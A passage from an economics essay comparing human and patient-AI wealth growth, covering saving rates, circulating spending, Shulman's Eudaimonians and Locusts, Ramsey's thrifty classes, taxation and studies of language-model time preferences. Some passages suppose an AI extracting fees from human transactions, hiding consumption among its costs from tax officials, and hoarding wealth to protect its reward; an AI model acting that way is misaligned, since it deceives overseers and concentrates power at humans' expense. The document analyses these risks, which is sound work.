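Labour's share could also fall a long way without reaching zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that it would reach zero only under one of two extreme conditions: machines can replace humans perfectly in every task, or capital keeps growing forever because it always earns more than savers demand. Albrecht doubts the second condition, partly because consumers may not pay much for the trillionth semiconductor. Machines would then lose value as they multiplied, as they do in Trammell's first function.

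### Money that stays among humans

Which side of this debate is right hardly matters for humans' joint wealth, because when one human pays another for a service, humans as a group still have the money.

Suppose humans own capital that earns 100 units a year, and everyone spends 80% of their income on human services. The owners of capital pay 80 units to chefs and musicians, who spend 64 of those on tutors and therapists, who spend about 51 on other people's services, and so on. These payments add up to 400 units, more than the capital earns, because the same money changes hands many times. Each payment is also income for the person who receives it, so total human income is 500 units. Humans spend 5 of the remaining 100 units on machine goods and reinvest the other 95.

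Official statistics would show people consuming 405 units out of 500, or 81% of their income. That looks extravagant, but

joint saving = (100 + 400) − (5 + 400) = 95

The 400 appears once as wages and once as spending, so it cancels out. Humans together reinvest 95 of the 100 units their capital earned. If the price of every human service doubled, official consumption would rise to 805 units out of 900, and humans would still reinvest 95.

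If the capital is worth 1,000 units and earns 10%, human wealth grows by 9.5% a year. A patient AI earning the same return would need about 139 years to double its wealth relative to human wealth. Mistaking the 81% for the share of capital income that people consume would give a doubling time of less than nine years.

Spending this much on human services would gradually spread capital to the people who provide them. If everyone reinvests 19% of their income, the original owners add only 19 units to their wealth, while the people who sold them services add 76.

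All this depends on workers having little else to contribute. In Baumol's economy, workers who teach can't also make chairs, so if consumers insist on a fixed number of lessons per chair, growth slows towards zero as workers move into teaching. In Trammell's version, machines build other machines without human help, so the number of musicians has no effect on how fast capital grows. But as long as AI still needs human engineers and electricians, an engineer who becomes a private chef slows investment, because even though the chef's salary is still a transfer, the machines the engineer would have built are lost.

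### Where the money leaks out

Human services also use things that humans don't provide, such as the hall, lighting and transport for a concert, and the musicians spend part of their fees on machine goods. The table shows how much humans together would reinvest if some of the 400 units went elsewhere. The first row is the original example, and each other row changes one thing.

| What happens to the 400 units | Humans reinvest | An AI owner receives |
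|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to human workers, who buy no extra machine goods | 95 | 0 |
| 5% pays for energy and machine time | 75 | 0 |
| The workers spend 10% of it on extra machine goods | 55 | 0 |
| A booking platform that an AI owns takes a 20% fee | 15 | 80 |

These small percentages reduce reinvestment so much because they apply to the 400 units of services, while humans have only 100 units of capital income to reinvest. If the AI's platform charged 25%, humans would consume slightly more than they earned and their wealth would shrink. The more often money circulates among humans, the more chances a patient AI has to charge a fee. It would gain most by owning whatever humans need to find and pay one another.

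At first, workers who are paid for human services will probably spend more on machine goods. Under Trammell's first function, people with small budgets buy only machine goods, and many of those who sell services after losing their jobs will own very little. If a satiated billionaire hires a hundred of them, the money goes to people who still want houses and cars.

In a conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel raised a more general objection. Humans buy services from one another, but they also buy goods from the machine economy, which has no need for human services such as making coffee. Money therefore flows from the human economy to the machine economy but not back, so the human economy should keep shrinking as a share of the whole.

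The objection is correct if AI systems own the machines. While humans own them, income from the machines comes back to humans as profits, such as the 100 units of capital income in the example. As AI systems come to own more of the capital, less comes back. How fast this happens depends on the leak, not on how much people pay each other. If the leak stays at 5% of what human capital earns, then at a 10% return human wealth grows half a percentage point a year more slowly than AI wealth. If people only ever want 5 units of machine goods, the ratio of human to AI wealth levels off at 95% of its starting value.

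If Shulman is right and people abandon human services, the effect on reinvestment depends on what they pay for the replacements. Robot nannies and tutors that cost 4 units in total would only lower human reinvestment from 95 units to 91. But parents can become very attached to a particular nanny. If a patient AI owned the robots their children loved and charged 40 units for them, humans would reinvest 55 units.

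## Human aims that can always use more resources

Some people have aims that no amount of wealth could complete, such as maximizing the number of happy lives, exploring every star, building ever larger monuments or spreading a faith. People with such aims still have a reason to reinvest once they have all the comforts they want, and as the λ example showed, even a weak aim can be enough. But pursuing these aims can also use up any amount of wealth. An open-ended aim could therefore keep humans as wealthy as a patient AI for centuries or bankrupt them within a year, depending mostly on when they have to spend the money.

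### Aims that can wait

Suppose three human foundations and a patient AI each own 100 units. Investments grow tenfold by a later period, as they would in 23 years at a 10% return.

| What the foundation wants | Spends now | Owns later | Compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many happy lives as possible, at any time | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| To cure a disease in people alive now, for 30 units, then create happy lives | 30 | 700 | 0.70 |
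| To help today's poor, who could use far more than 100 units | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If a happy life costs one unit, the foundation that waits can create 1,000 lives instead of 100. The foundation that cures the disease loses 30% of its wealth relative to the AI, but only once. If a new emergency took 30% of its wealth every period, it would have about a third of the AI's wealth after three periods.

If a foundation's resources grow tenfold while it waits, waiting is worthwhile only if each unit later does at least a tenth as much good as a unit today. A new happy life may be worth just as much whenever it begins, but helping the poor achieves less if they get richer in the meantime. If they also become ten times as rich, waiting does as much good as giving today if η is 1, but only a tenth as much if η is 2.

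When a donor should spend also depends on other donors. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. The patient ones often invest everything for a long time, while the impatient ones spend. In an online discussion, Trammell guessed that if a perfectly patient donor shared a narrow cause with one equally rich donor of ordinary impatience, the patient donor should start spending after about 50 years. A donor who wanted to raise human consumption in general might have to wait about a thousand years, and would probably never reach that point.

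When a donor gives money away now, the recipients may invest it rather than spend it. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it at 7% a year. After a century they would have $8.68 trillion, as much as a foundation that had kept the money and earned the same return. The gift makes the donor poorer without reducing humanity's total wealth. However, very poor people would probably spend much of the money on food and housing.

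### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman asked how much people with generous aims would lose to rivals who cared only about growth. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can settle star systems first and fill them with people later.

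Both civilisations would send out probes that land, build copies of themselves and send those copies further. Each probe would need an AI, star maps and a huge library of technology. The Eudaimonians' probes would also need instructions to create happy societies eventually, or just to obey later orders. Shulman guesses that this might add a billionth to the data on board. Since engines, shielding and factories could weigh far more than the data, the extra instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Random events such as meteorite collisions would matter more.

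These numbers are illustrative, but the argument doesn't depend on their precision. Even if the penalty were a thousand times larger, the Eudaimonians would be only 10 light years behind after travelling 10 billion.

Shulman's argument works because the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. Only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, so the race ends before a tiny difference in speed can add up to much. If the reachable universe were endless, any speed penalty would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and claim everything beyond them. As unclaimed space runs out, the Eudaimonians also have less reason to spend resources on speed and can start building.

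A patient AI could behave like the Locusts. Humans who wanted to create happy lives could keep up by reinvesting nearly everything during the expansion. They would then consume what they owned once there was nothing left to claim. On Earth, it is harder to know when to stop reinvesting. A foundation that stopped in 2100 to build its ideal society would fall behind any AI that went on compounding, and might then find it hard to protect what it had built.

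### What can go wrong during the wait

A reader pointed out to Shulman that waiting until the last galaxy is settled takes extraordinary self-control. He replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. But humans would still have to decide to send such probes and then leave them alone.

Aims can also change during the wait. A foundation replaces its staff every few decades, and the new people bring their own values. Computers can preserve aims better by comparing copies and correcting errors. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that AI systems need not age, and that people could reset a system whose goals had drifted. But if a line of probes had one chance in 100 million each year of permanently losing its aim, its chance of still having that aim after a billion years would be only about one in 22,000. Such errors would probably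 favour the Locusts, because a Eudaimonian probe that lost its aim might keep expanding.

People who stop expanding also need to be able to defend what they have. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) describes a future in which colonists have been racing into space for hundreds of thousands of years. Those at the front spend almost nothing on luxuries, because anyone who did has fallen behind. But Hanson thinks colonists could leave a tiny fraction of their resources far behind the frontier and remain competitive for a long time. Those who stayed there could develop their settlements in peace, since crossing space to conquer one would take more resources than the settlement was worth.

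Hanson therefore supports much of Shulman's argument, as long as defence takes few resources. But long-range weapons might make a settlement easy to destroy, even if nobody could profit from taking it over. Assadi lists three conditions that could let people choose their future instead of having competition decide it: a strong advantage for defenders, a world government, and strong cooperation between rival powers. If none held, it might never be safe to stop competing, and people might never pursue the aim they had postponed.

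The race itself could also use a lot of resources. Suppose humans and an AI each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. In the contest model used earlier for lawsuits, with *m* equal to 1, each side uses up a quarter of a galaxy, or half of what it owns, and on average they split the prize. A real race might use much less, because near the speed of light, a lot of extra energy adds only a little speed. But rivals could also use their resources to send more ships.

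In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler calls Shulman's argument thought-provoking but "far from unassailable", because some values may hold back expansion more than others. Buhler argues elsewhere that a wish to prevent suffering is especially hard to postpone. Colonists who want more happiness can create it later, but those who also want to avoid suffering must, unlike the Locusts, make sure from the start that the minds running their probes do not suffer and prevent terrible conflicts before they meet their rivals.

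### Will patient people inherit the future?

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013) argues more broadly that long-run aims will gain influence. Christiano thinks competition favours patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the future may have more children or use their political influence to shape distant events. Christiano expects that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

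He explains that this hasn't happened already because people cannot make their children share their values, and an organisation gradually takes on the values of the people it hires. Machines that kept their aims could remove this obstacle.

Christiano also expects most human long-run aims to be fairly kind, because people think more generously about the distant future than about next week. He guesses that, by his own standards, a future shaped by everyone's long-run aims would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not 1,000 times worse. A reader objected that this assumes people will soon build machines that have altruistic aims, keep them, and are efficient enough to survive competition. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle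 this, but put the probability below 90%.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests the argument with a model from evolutionary game theory. If *x* is a group's share of the population and *f* is the rate at which its values spread, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − average *f*)

so a group grows whenever its values spread faster than average. Suppose 1% of people are altruists who care about the long run, and their values spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, compared with 1 for everyone else. They make up 10% of the population after 5 years and 60% after 10. With a rate of 1.1, the equation gives about 17 years to reach even 5%, although Crawford reports 7.

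Crawford adds fanatics, who care just as much about the distant future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% of the population, and their values spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics take over. Crawford admits that fanatics are unlikely to stay ahead forever, but finds it just as implausible that altruists would always outpace every fanatical group. If the model described wealth instead of followers, a patient AI with better returns could overtake the altruists in the same way.

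Crawford also argues that people who care about the long run may lose influence because they are careful. They worry about unintended consequences and about whether they have the right values, so they hesitate to do anything drastic. A politician who thinks only about the next election may have no such doubts, yet may still change the world for centuries.

These criticisms do more to weaken Christiano's claim about which aims will win than his claim that patience is an advantage. Careful people can still save, since investing in a broad fund is not a drastic step. Their caution would hurt them most if a single early decision, such as who controls the most powerful AI, settled the outcome before their savings had time to grow. But if patience is an advantage, humans who are less patient than AI systems would fall behind. Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, humans could save as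 an AI does, but they will do so only if they want something that makes saving worthwhile.

### Consumption and investment at once

Some open-ended projects return part of the resources they use. If a project uses 10 units and later brings in resources worth 6 units today, humans have consumed only 4. A research institute that studies the universe out of curiosity might be an example, if its discoveries occasionally improved machines.

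A space colony could return far more. Shulman has estimated that a probe could eventually harvest at least 10^25 times the energy used in its journey, and the colony could send designs, discoveries and films home by radio. But this would take time. If investors could earn a 10% return at home, a colony that took 100 years to repay them would have to return about 22,000 times what they put in, which a successful colony could easily do. At a 100% return, money invested at home would grow by a factor of 10^25 in 58 years. Even people who only wanted to expand might then do better to keep building on Earth for a while, unless a rival was about to claim the star.

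The colonists might also keep everything for themselves, in which case the people who paid for the journey have in effect made a gift. If the colonists are human, humans as a group have still made an investment, but each potential sponsor would prefer somebody else to pay.

Digital minds that work for a living are another mixed case. Suppose one unit spent on an ordinary machine returns 1.1 units a year later, while one unit spent running a happy digital mind returns 0.9 units, because the mind spends some of its time on friendship and music. The mind's owner would then be 0.2 units behind a patient AI that runs only machines. The owner of a digital mind that did no work would be 1.1 units behind. Someone who wants to create happy lives could therefore support five and a half times as many working minds as idle ones for the same loss of relative wealth.

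Competition would pressure the owner to cut the friendship and music. Assadi describes how digital minds could evolve to be better at their jobs, and in an extreme case suggested by Nick Bostrom, they might lose consciousness because it had no economic use. Their owner would then have kept up with the AI without creating any happy lives.

### Cheap values and values that scale

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines what people would do with enormous wealth if some of their values could be fully satisfied with few resources and others could always be furthered with more. As in the λ example, people who get rich enough should devote most of their extra resources to the second kind.

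Those values need not be altruistic. Someone might collect galaxies, build endless shrines to themselves or want larger works of art than a rival has. The essay also notes that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion they would earn at a 5% return. It treats this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more generous. The evidence is weak partly because a patient altruist might save for decades before giving anything, but few billionaires seem to be doing that.

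How much people lose when AI systems outgrow them depends on whether their aims can always use more resources. Suppose humans' share of all resources falls from 99% to 10%. Someone who wants a comfortable life for everyone alive may lose nothing, because a tiny fraction of a galaxy would be enough. But someone who wants as many happy lives as possible loses about 90% of what they could have achieved.

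People whose values can be largely satisfied with limited resources can therefore often make a deal with people whose values can always use more. In the essay's example, most people want a familiar kind of utopia, while a minority wants to maximise total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups that could always use more resources would find it much harder to agree, because they would be competing for the same galaxies. They could still do well if the same resources served both groups' values. For instance, if one group valued bliss and the other valued wisdom, they could create people who had both.

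Forethought guesses that altruists might be about ten times as common among people whose aims can always use more resources as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of the people competing for distant galaxies. Altruists could also be vulnerable to extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless the altruists handed over their resources.

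Trade could also transfer wealth to patient AI much faster than compounding would. People who care only about their own lifetimes might sell their claims on distant galaxies to a patient AI for a few luxuries now. People who wanted those galaxies to support happy lives in the future would not sell them for so little.

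## How the human saving rate compares with that of patient AI

The calculations so far compare humans with an AI that reinvests everything it earns, but real AI systems may spend some of their income. At a 30% return, humans who consume 36% of their income fall behind a patient AI by 10.7 percentage points a year. If the AI spent 10% of its own income on things it wanted, humans would fall behind by 7.7 points a year. If it spent 36%, humans would keep pace.

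### Why an AI might reinvest everything

An AI system needs electricity, chips and repairs, but these are operating costs, like fuel for a lorry, and the system's owner subtracts them before calculating a return. Whether the system spends anything more depends on its goals.

If twice the resources always let an AI achieve twice as much of its aim, its η would be zero, like that of the person who wanted ever more copies of themselves. It would do best to reinvest everything as long as *r* stayed above ρ.

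Its ρ might also be very low. Hanson argues in *Evolved Desires* that sexual reproduction makes animals impatient. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so evolution should make the parent value resources for the child half as much as resources for itself. Since only the child can use resources a generation later, the parent discounts the future by half per generation, or about 2.3% a year if a generation lasts 30 years. Software that copies itself exactly would not have this reason to discount.

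In the conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel expects competition to produce patient AIs even if nobody sets out to build them. Patel argues that firms and agents that grow will make up more and more of the economy, and that those that like to spend money on human services probably won't grow fastest. The winners will save more and always want more of some resource, such as computing power, and their reason for wanting it hardly matters. Patel's extreme example is a von Neumann probe, a machine that turns each solar system it reaches into more probes. A probe whose only goal is to make more probes has no reason to distinguish consumption from investment.

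This argument applies best to AIs that control their own resources. An AI company's shareholders can take the profits out and spend them, even if its AI systems would reinvest them in growth.

Competition also selects for good investing, which may conflict with valuing resources in direct proportion to their amount. A reader of Hanson's post gave an example in which each member of a species can have either 100 offspring for certain or an even chance of 1 or 1,000. If all the gamblers share the same luck, gambling gives a higher average, about 500. But after one good and one bad generation, the gamblers have multiplied 1,000-fold and the cautious 10,000-fold. Over many generations, the cautious almost certainly outnumber the gamblers. An AI that cared only about the average would gamble every time, so it could lose to more cautious competitors even if it saved at the ideal rate.

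Hanson concludes that selection favours creatures that care about the logarithm of their success when a risk affects all their relatives at once. Shulman disagrees, because there may be only a few big gambles, and the prize is limited. An AI might value a 1% chance of getting the whole Solar System as much as a guaranteed 1% of it, and if it won, it might never need to gamble again. Hanson replies that a fight over the Solar System would be only one of many chances to go extinct in the next trillion years. If Shulman is right, such an AI's gambles would be a greater danger to humans than its high saving rate.

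Trammell and Patel apply similar reasoning to investors. Investors who follow the Kelly rule choose the investments that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If everyone saves the same share of income and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

### Competition among copies

An AI that wants to save all its income may have none left after paying its running costs. Suppose it charges 10 units a year for a job and uses computing that costs 4. If other companies can run as many equally good copies as they like, they will undercut one another until the price is close to 4. The AI then earns just enough to keep running, and the 4 units go to the owners of the chips and power stations. As long as those owners are human, humans receive all the income that anyone could save.

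But this reasoning would also imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their prices towards their costs too. Some companies keep earning more than they spend because their product is better, their costs fall as they expand, or their customers would find it hard to leave. An AI could have the same advantages.

An AI can accumulate a lot of capital even from a thin profit margin. Suppose it sells 100 units of work a year, keeps 1 unit after costs and invests it at 30%. After 20 years it owns about 1,340 units, and its investments earn four times as much as its customers pay it. Someone who started with 3.3 units and reinvested everything would have just as much, so when returns are high, it is much better to own capital already than to have to earn it. If the AI's sales also grew by 30% a year, its savings after 20 years would match those of someone who started with 20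 units.

Low wages do not slow an AI that already owns capital, because its investments earn the same return whatever its work is worth. A philanthropist could deliberately create such an owner by endowing a foundation for AI systems to run forever, with instructions to advance science and reinvest the income from its patents. The AI systems could follow these instructions without any human ever receiving the income.

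So competition among copies could keep AI systems poor if they have to live on what they earn from their work, as most humans do today. This is much less reassuring if AI systems own companies or inherit a fortune.

An AI might also hide consumption among its costs. For example, it could buy more computing than its job requires and use the extra for something it enjoys. Tax officials would struggle to tell this spending from a real cost, but it would still leave the AI with less to invest.

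### AIs that want little or own little

Some AI systems may have wants that take few resources to satisfy. Companies train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, so an AI might come to want the reward itself, which could be just a number in a computer. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares such an AI to a dog that works for food. A hungry dog is much less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when someone has spilled food nearby. Redwood therefore proposes satisfying these wants so that the AI can concentrate on research that humans cannot easily check.

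An AI that had all the reward it wanted might leave a fortune idle, like the contented humans Keynes imagined. Or it might keep accumulating wealth to make sure nobody could ever take the reward away, and it is hard to say how much wealth that would take.

AI systems may also never own much. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel mostly assume that humans remain the owners. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, even if everyone respects human property, because the AIs that aim for the highest returns will earn them. If AIs are not allowed to own capital, he thinks they will find it very hard to do business.

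Mowshowitz's conclusion holds only if humans earn lower returns than AIs or keep consuming a substantial share of their income. If humans earned the same return and reinvested nearly everything, an AI that started with 1% of all wealth would still have about 1% a century later.

### Measuring the patience of language models

Economists often measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and researchers have put such questions to language models. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that assumes

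value today = amount / (1 + *k* × days of delay)

A higher *k* means less patience. The human comparison group had a *k* of about 0.013, so $100 received in a month is worth about $72 today. The models' *k* was three to eight times lower, so the same $100 is worth $89 to $95.

Taken literally, the formula implies that even these models would save very little. They would demand a return of roughly 60% to 160% to wait a year, and the humans would demand 475%. But people willingly hold shares that return far less, so the questionnaire is no better than the experiments on human discount rates at predicting how a person or model would manage a fortune.

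The models' choices were also inconsistent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some versions the model had a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Only leading companies' models, such as the Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

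*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar problem with sums of up to about $85. Most of the models it covers, including several reasoning models, did not consistently become more willing to wait when the reward for waiting was bigger or the delay was shorter.

People can easily change these preferences. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models chose the later option when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly changed a model's internal activity, which multiplied its odds of preferring a long-term answer by about 3.4. They also cite earlier work that steered models' attitudes to risk.

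None of these models owned anything, and a future AI owner may be patient because its developer or founder wanted it to be. A model that chooses $50 today over $55 next month could still reinvest all of a trust fund if the trust's rules required it. These studies therefore give little reason to expect AI owners to be either thrifty or extravagant.

### Ramsey's two classes

Humans differ in how much they save, so human wealth as a whole may eventually depend on a thrifty minority.

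Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician after whom economists named the Ramsey rule, thought about this a century ago. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much a nation should save if it valued future people's enjoyment as much as its own. He called the alternative "ethically indefensible". He assumed that there was a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and derived a rule:

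saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment

In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. A family with £5,000 has already reached Bliss, so it has no reason to save more, however patient it is.

Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (Mitra and Sorger 2013, *On Ramsey's conjecture*).

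Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow. Suppose three households have a ρ of 1%, 2% and 3%. Machines still need workers in this economy, so the return on machines falls as the households accumulate more. The most patient household keeps saving until the return falls to 1%. At that return the other two prefer to consume more now and less later, so they eventually spend all their wealth and then live on their wages. The most patient household ends up owning all the capital, and would even if the second household's ρ were 1.01%.

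Becker showed that this is the only state in which such an economy can stay unchanged, but not that the economy must reach it. If households make decisions once per period, wealth can move in cycles, and impatient households may keep some of it. Mitra and Sorger proved that if households can adjust continuously, as in Ramsey's original paper, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time, whatever the starting point. In Bewley's version, where households can borrow, the less patient households end up consuming nothing.

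If a patient AI joined Becker's economy, it would eventually own all the capital, and humans would live on their wages. Advanced AI could remove those wages, but it could also stop the return on capital from falling if machines could build more machines without human workers. At a constant 30% return, someone with a ρ of 3% has no reason to run down their wealth. They get richer every year, although their share of total wealth shrinks.

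A low ρ also no longer guarantees that someone ends up with the most wealth in an economy that keeps growing. At a 30% return, the Ramsey rule implies that someone with a ρ of zero and an η of 2 gets 15% richer each year, while someone with a ρ of 5% and an η of 1 gets 25% richer. The less patient person would eventually own almost everything, because their lower η makes them more willing to save for a future self who will already be rich.

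### How savers change the average

In Trammell's version of Ramsey's idea, the explorer ends up with most of the wealth because he never has enough, not because of his ρ. Trammell told Patel that a taste for human services doesn't by itself make a person fall behind in wealth. If one person wants a human therapist and another is happy with an AI, but both tire of machine-made goods equally quickly, they should save about the same.

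Imas doubted that many people want to accumulate wealth for its own sake, but he had no answer to the point that a few such people could be enough if wealth became very concentrated.

Suppose everyone earns a 10% return. People who own 90% of human wealth consume half their income, so their wealth grows at 5% a year. The owners of the other 10% consume a twentieth of their income, so theirs grows at 9.5%. The table compares humans as a group with a patient AI.

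| Year | Savers' share of human wealth | Average growth of human wealth | Consumption gap | Human-to-AI wealth ratio, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.5% | 4.5 points | 1.00 |
| 50 | 51% | 7.3% | 2.7 points | 0.15 |
| 100 | 91% | 9.1% | 0.9 points | 0.07 |

The gap shrinks by four-fifths, although nobody changes their habits, because the savers come to own a larger share of human wealth. But by then humans as a group have lost most of their wealth relative to the AI. The gap never closes completely, because even the savers' wealth grows half a percentage point more slowly than the AI's.

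Savers and spenders would also fare very differently, which the average obscures. If humans began with 99% of all wealth and the AI with 1%, humans would still own 87% after a century, with 79% held by the savers and only 8% by the spenders. The spenders might not mind, since they would be about 148 times as rich as when they started, but they would have little say over how the rest of the wealth was used.

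Savers and their heirs also have to keep saving. Trammell and Patel expect much of the future to belong to those most willing and able to commit to doing so. They think an AI may be easier to hold to a policy than a human, so a family could put its fortune in a trust with an AI trustee that refused to let the children spend it. The trust could then grow as fast as a patient AI's wealth. But if no human could ever spend the money or decide what it was for, the trust would in effect be a patient AI.

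### Three cases at a 30% return

In the first case, people consume 20% of their income at the start and never want to consume more than that initial amount. They reinvest the rest because they also care about something else, such as future generations.

In the second, everyone has a constant η of 1.5 and a ρ of 1%, and wants wealth only to consume it later.

In the third case, the owners of 90% of human wealth behave as in the second, and the owners of the other 10% consume only 5% of their income.

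In each case a patient AI starts with 1% of all wealth and earns the same return.

| | Share of income consumed at the start | Gap at the start | Share consumed after 20 years | Gap after 20 years | AI's share of all wealth after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped wants and a reason to reinvest | 20% | 6.0 points | 0.06% | 0.02 points | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Constant η of 1.5 | 36% | 10.7 points | 36% | 10.7 points | 8% | 68% |
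| Mixed population | 33% | 9.8 points | 23% | 6.9 points | 5% | 16% |

As in the earlier examples, humans take a one-time loss if their wants are capped, but if η is constant, they fall behind patient AI just as fast in year 50 as in year 1.

The mixed case seems the most realistic, since a few very rich people consume a tiny fraction of their wealth while most households behave more like the second case. But its result depends heavily on the savers' initial share of human wealth, and 10% is only an assumption. If they started with 4%, roughly the share of American household wealth held by the 400 richest Americans, the AI would have 30% of all wealth after 50 years. If they started with 1%, the AI would have just over half.

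The AI's share of wealth also depends on how long the boom lasts. At 30% a year, the AI's wealth multiplies by about 400 in 20 years and by more than three million in 50. Shortages of land, materials or energy could lower the return long before then. If growth stopped after 20 years, the AI would have at most 8% of all wealth in all three cases.

### If the spenders tax the savers

The spenders may not accept losing their share. Christiano has said that a majority could tax savers, and in the mixed case the spenders may well have more votes.

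Such a tax could greatly reduce humans' share of all wealth. If the government taxed the savers just enough to keep them at 10% of human wealth, and gave the money to the spenders, the consumption gap would stay at 9.8 points instead of shrinking. After 50 years the AI would own 57% of all wealth instead of 16%. The government could avoid much of this loss by investing the revenue in a public fund instead of giving it to the spenders.

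The government could also tax the AI. If humans consume 36% of their income, a 36% tax on the AI's income would slow its growth just as much as consumption slows theirs, even if the government wasted all the revenue.

Collecting the tax would be harder. Trammell and Patel point out that capital can move to another country quickly when returns are high, because investors only have to redirect what they earn. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. The investor would have twice as much capital there as in the other country after about eight years at a 5% return, or after about 16 months at 30%.

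Trammell and Patel also discuss a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone. It would not discourage saving, but Mowshowitz notes that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense, so a patient AI would pay nothing. He thinks the tax would therefore speed up the shift of wealth to AIs. It may not if all the revenue goes back to humans, because the tax then only moves money between them. The shift would speed up only if the people who gained from the tax spent more of the money than the people who paid it would have.

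Any of these taxes requires a government that voters still control. Mowshowitz doubts that voters would keep that control once they were no longer needed as workers or soldiers.
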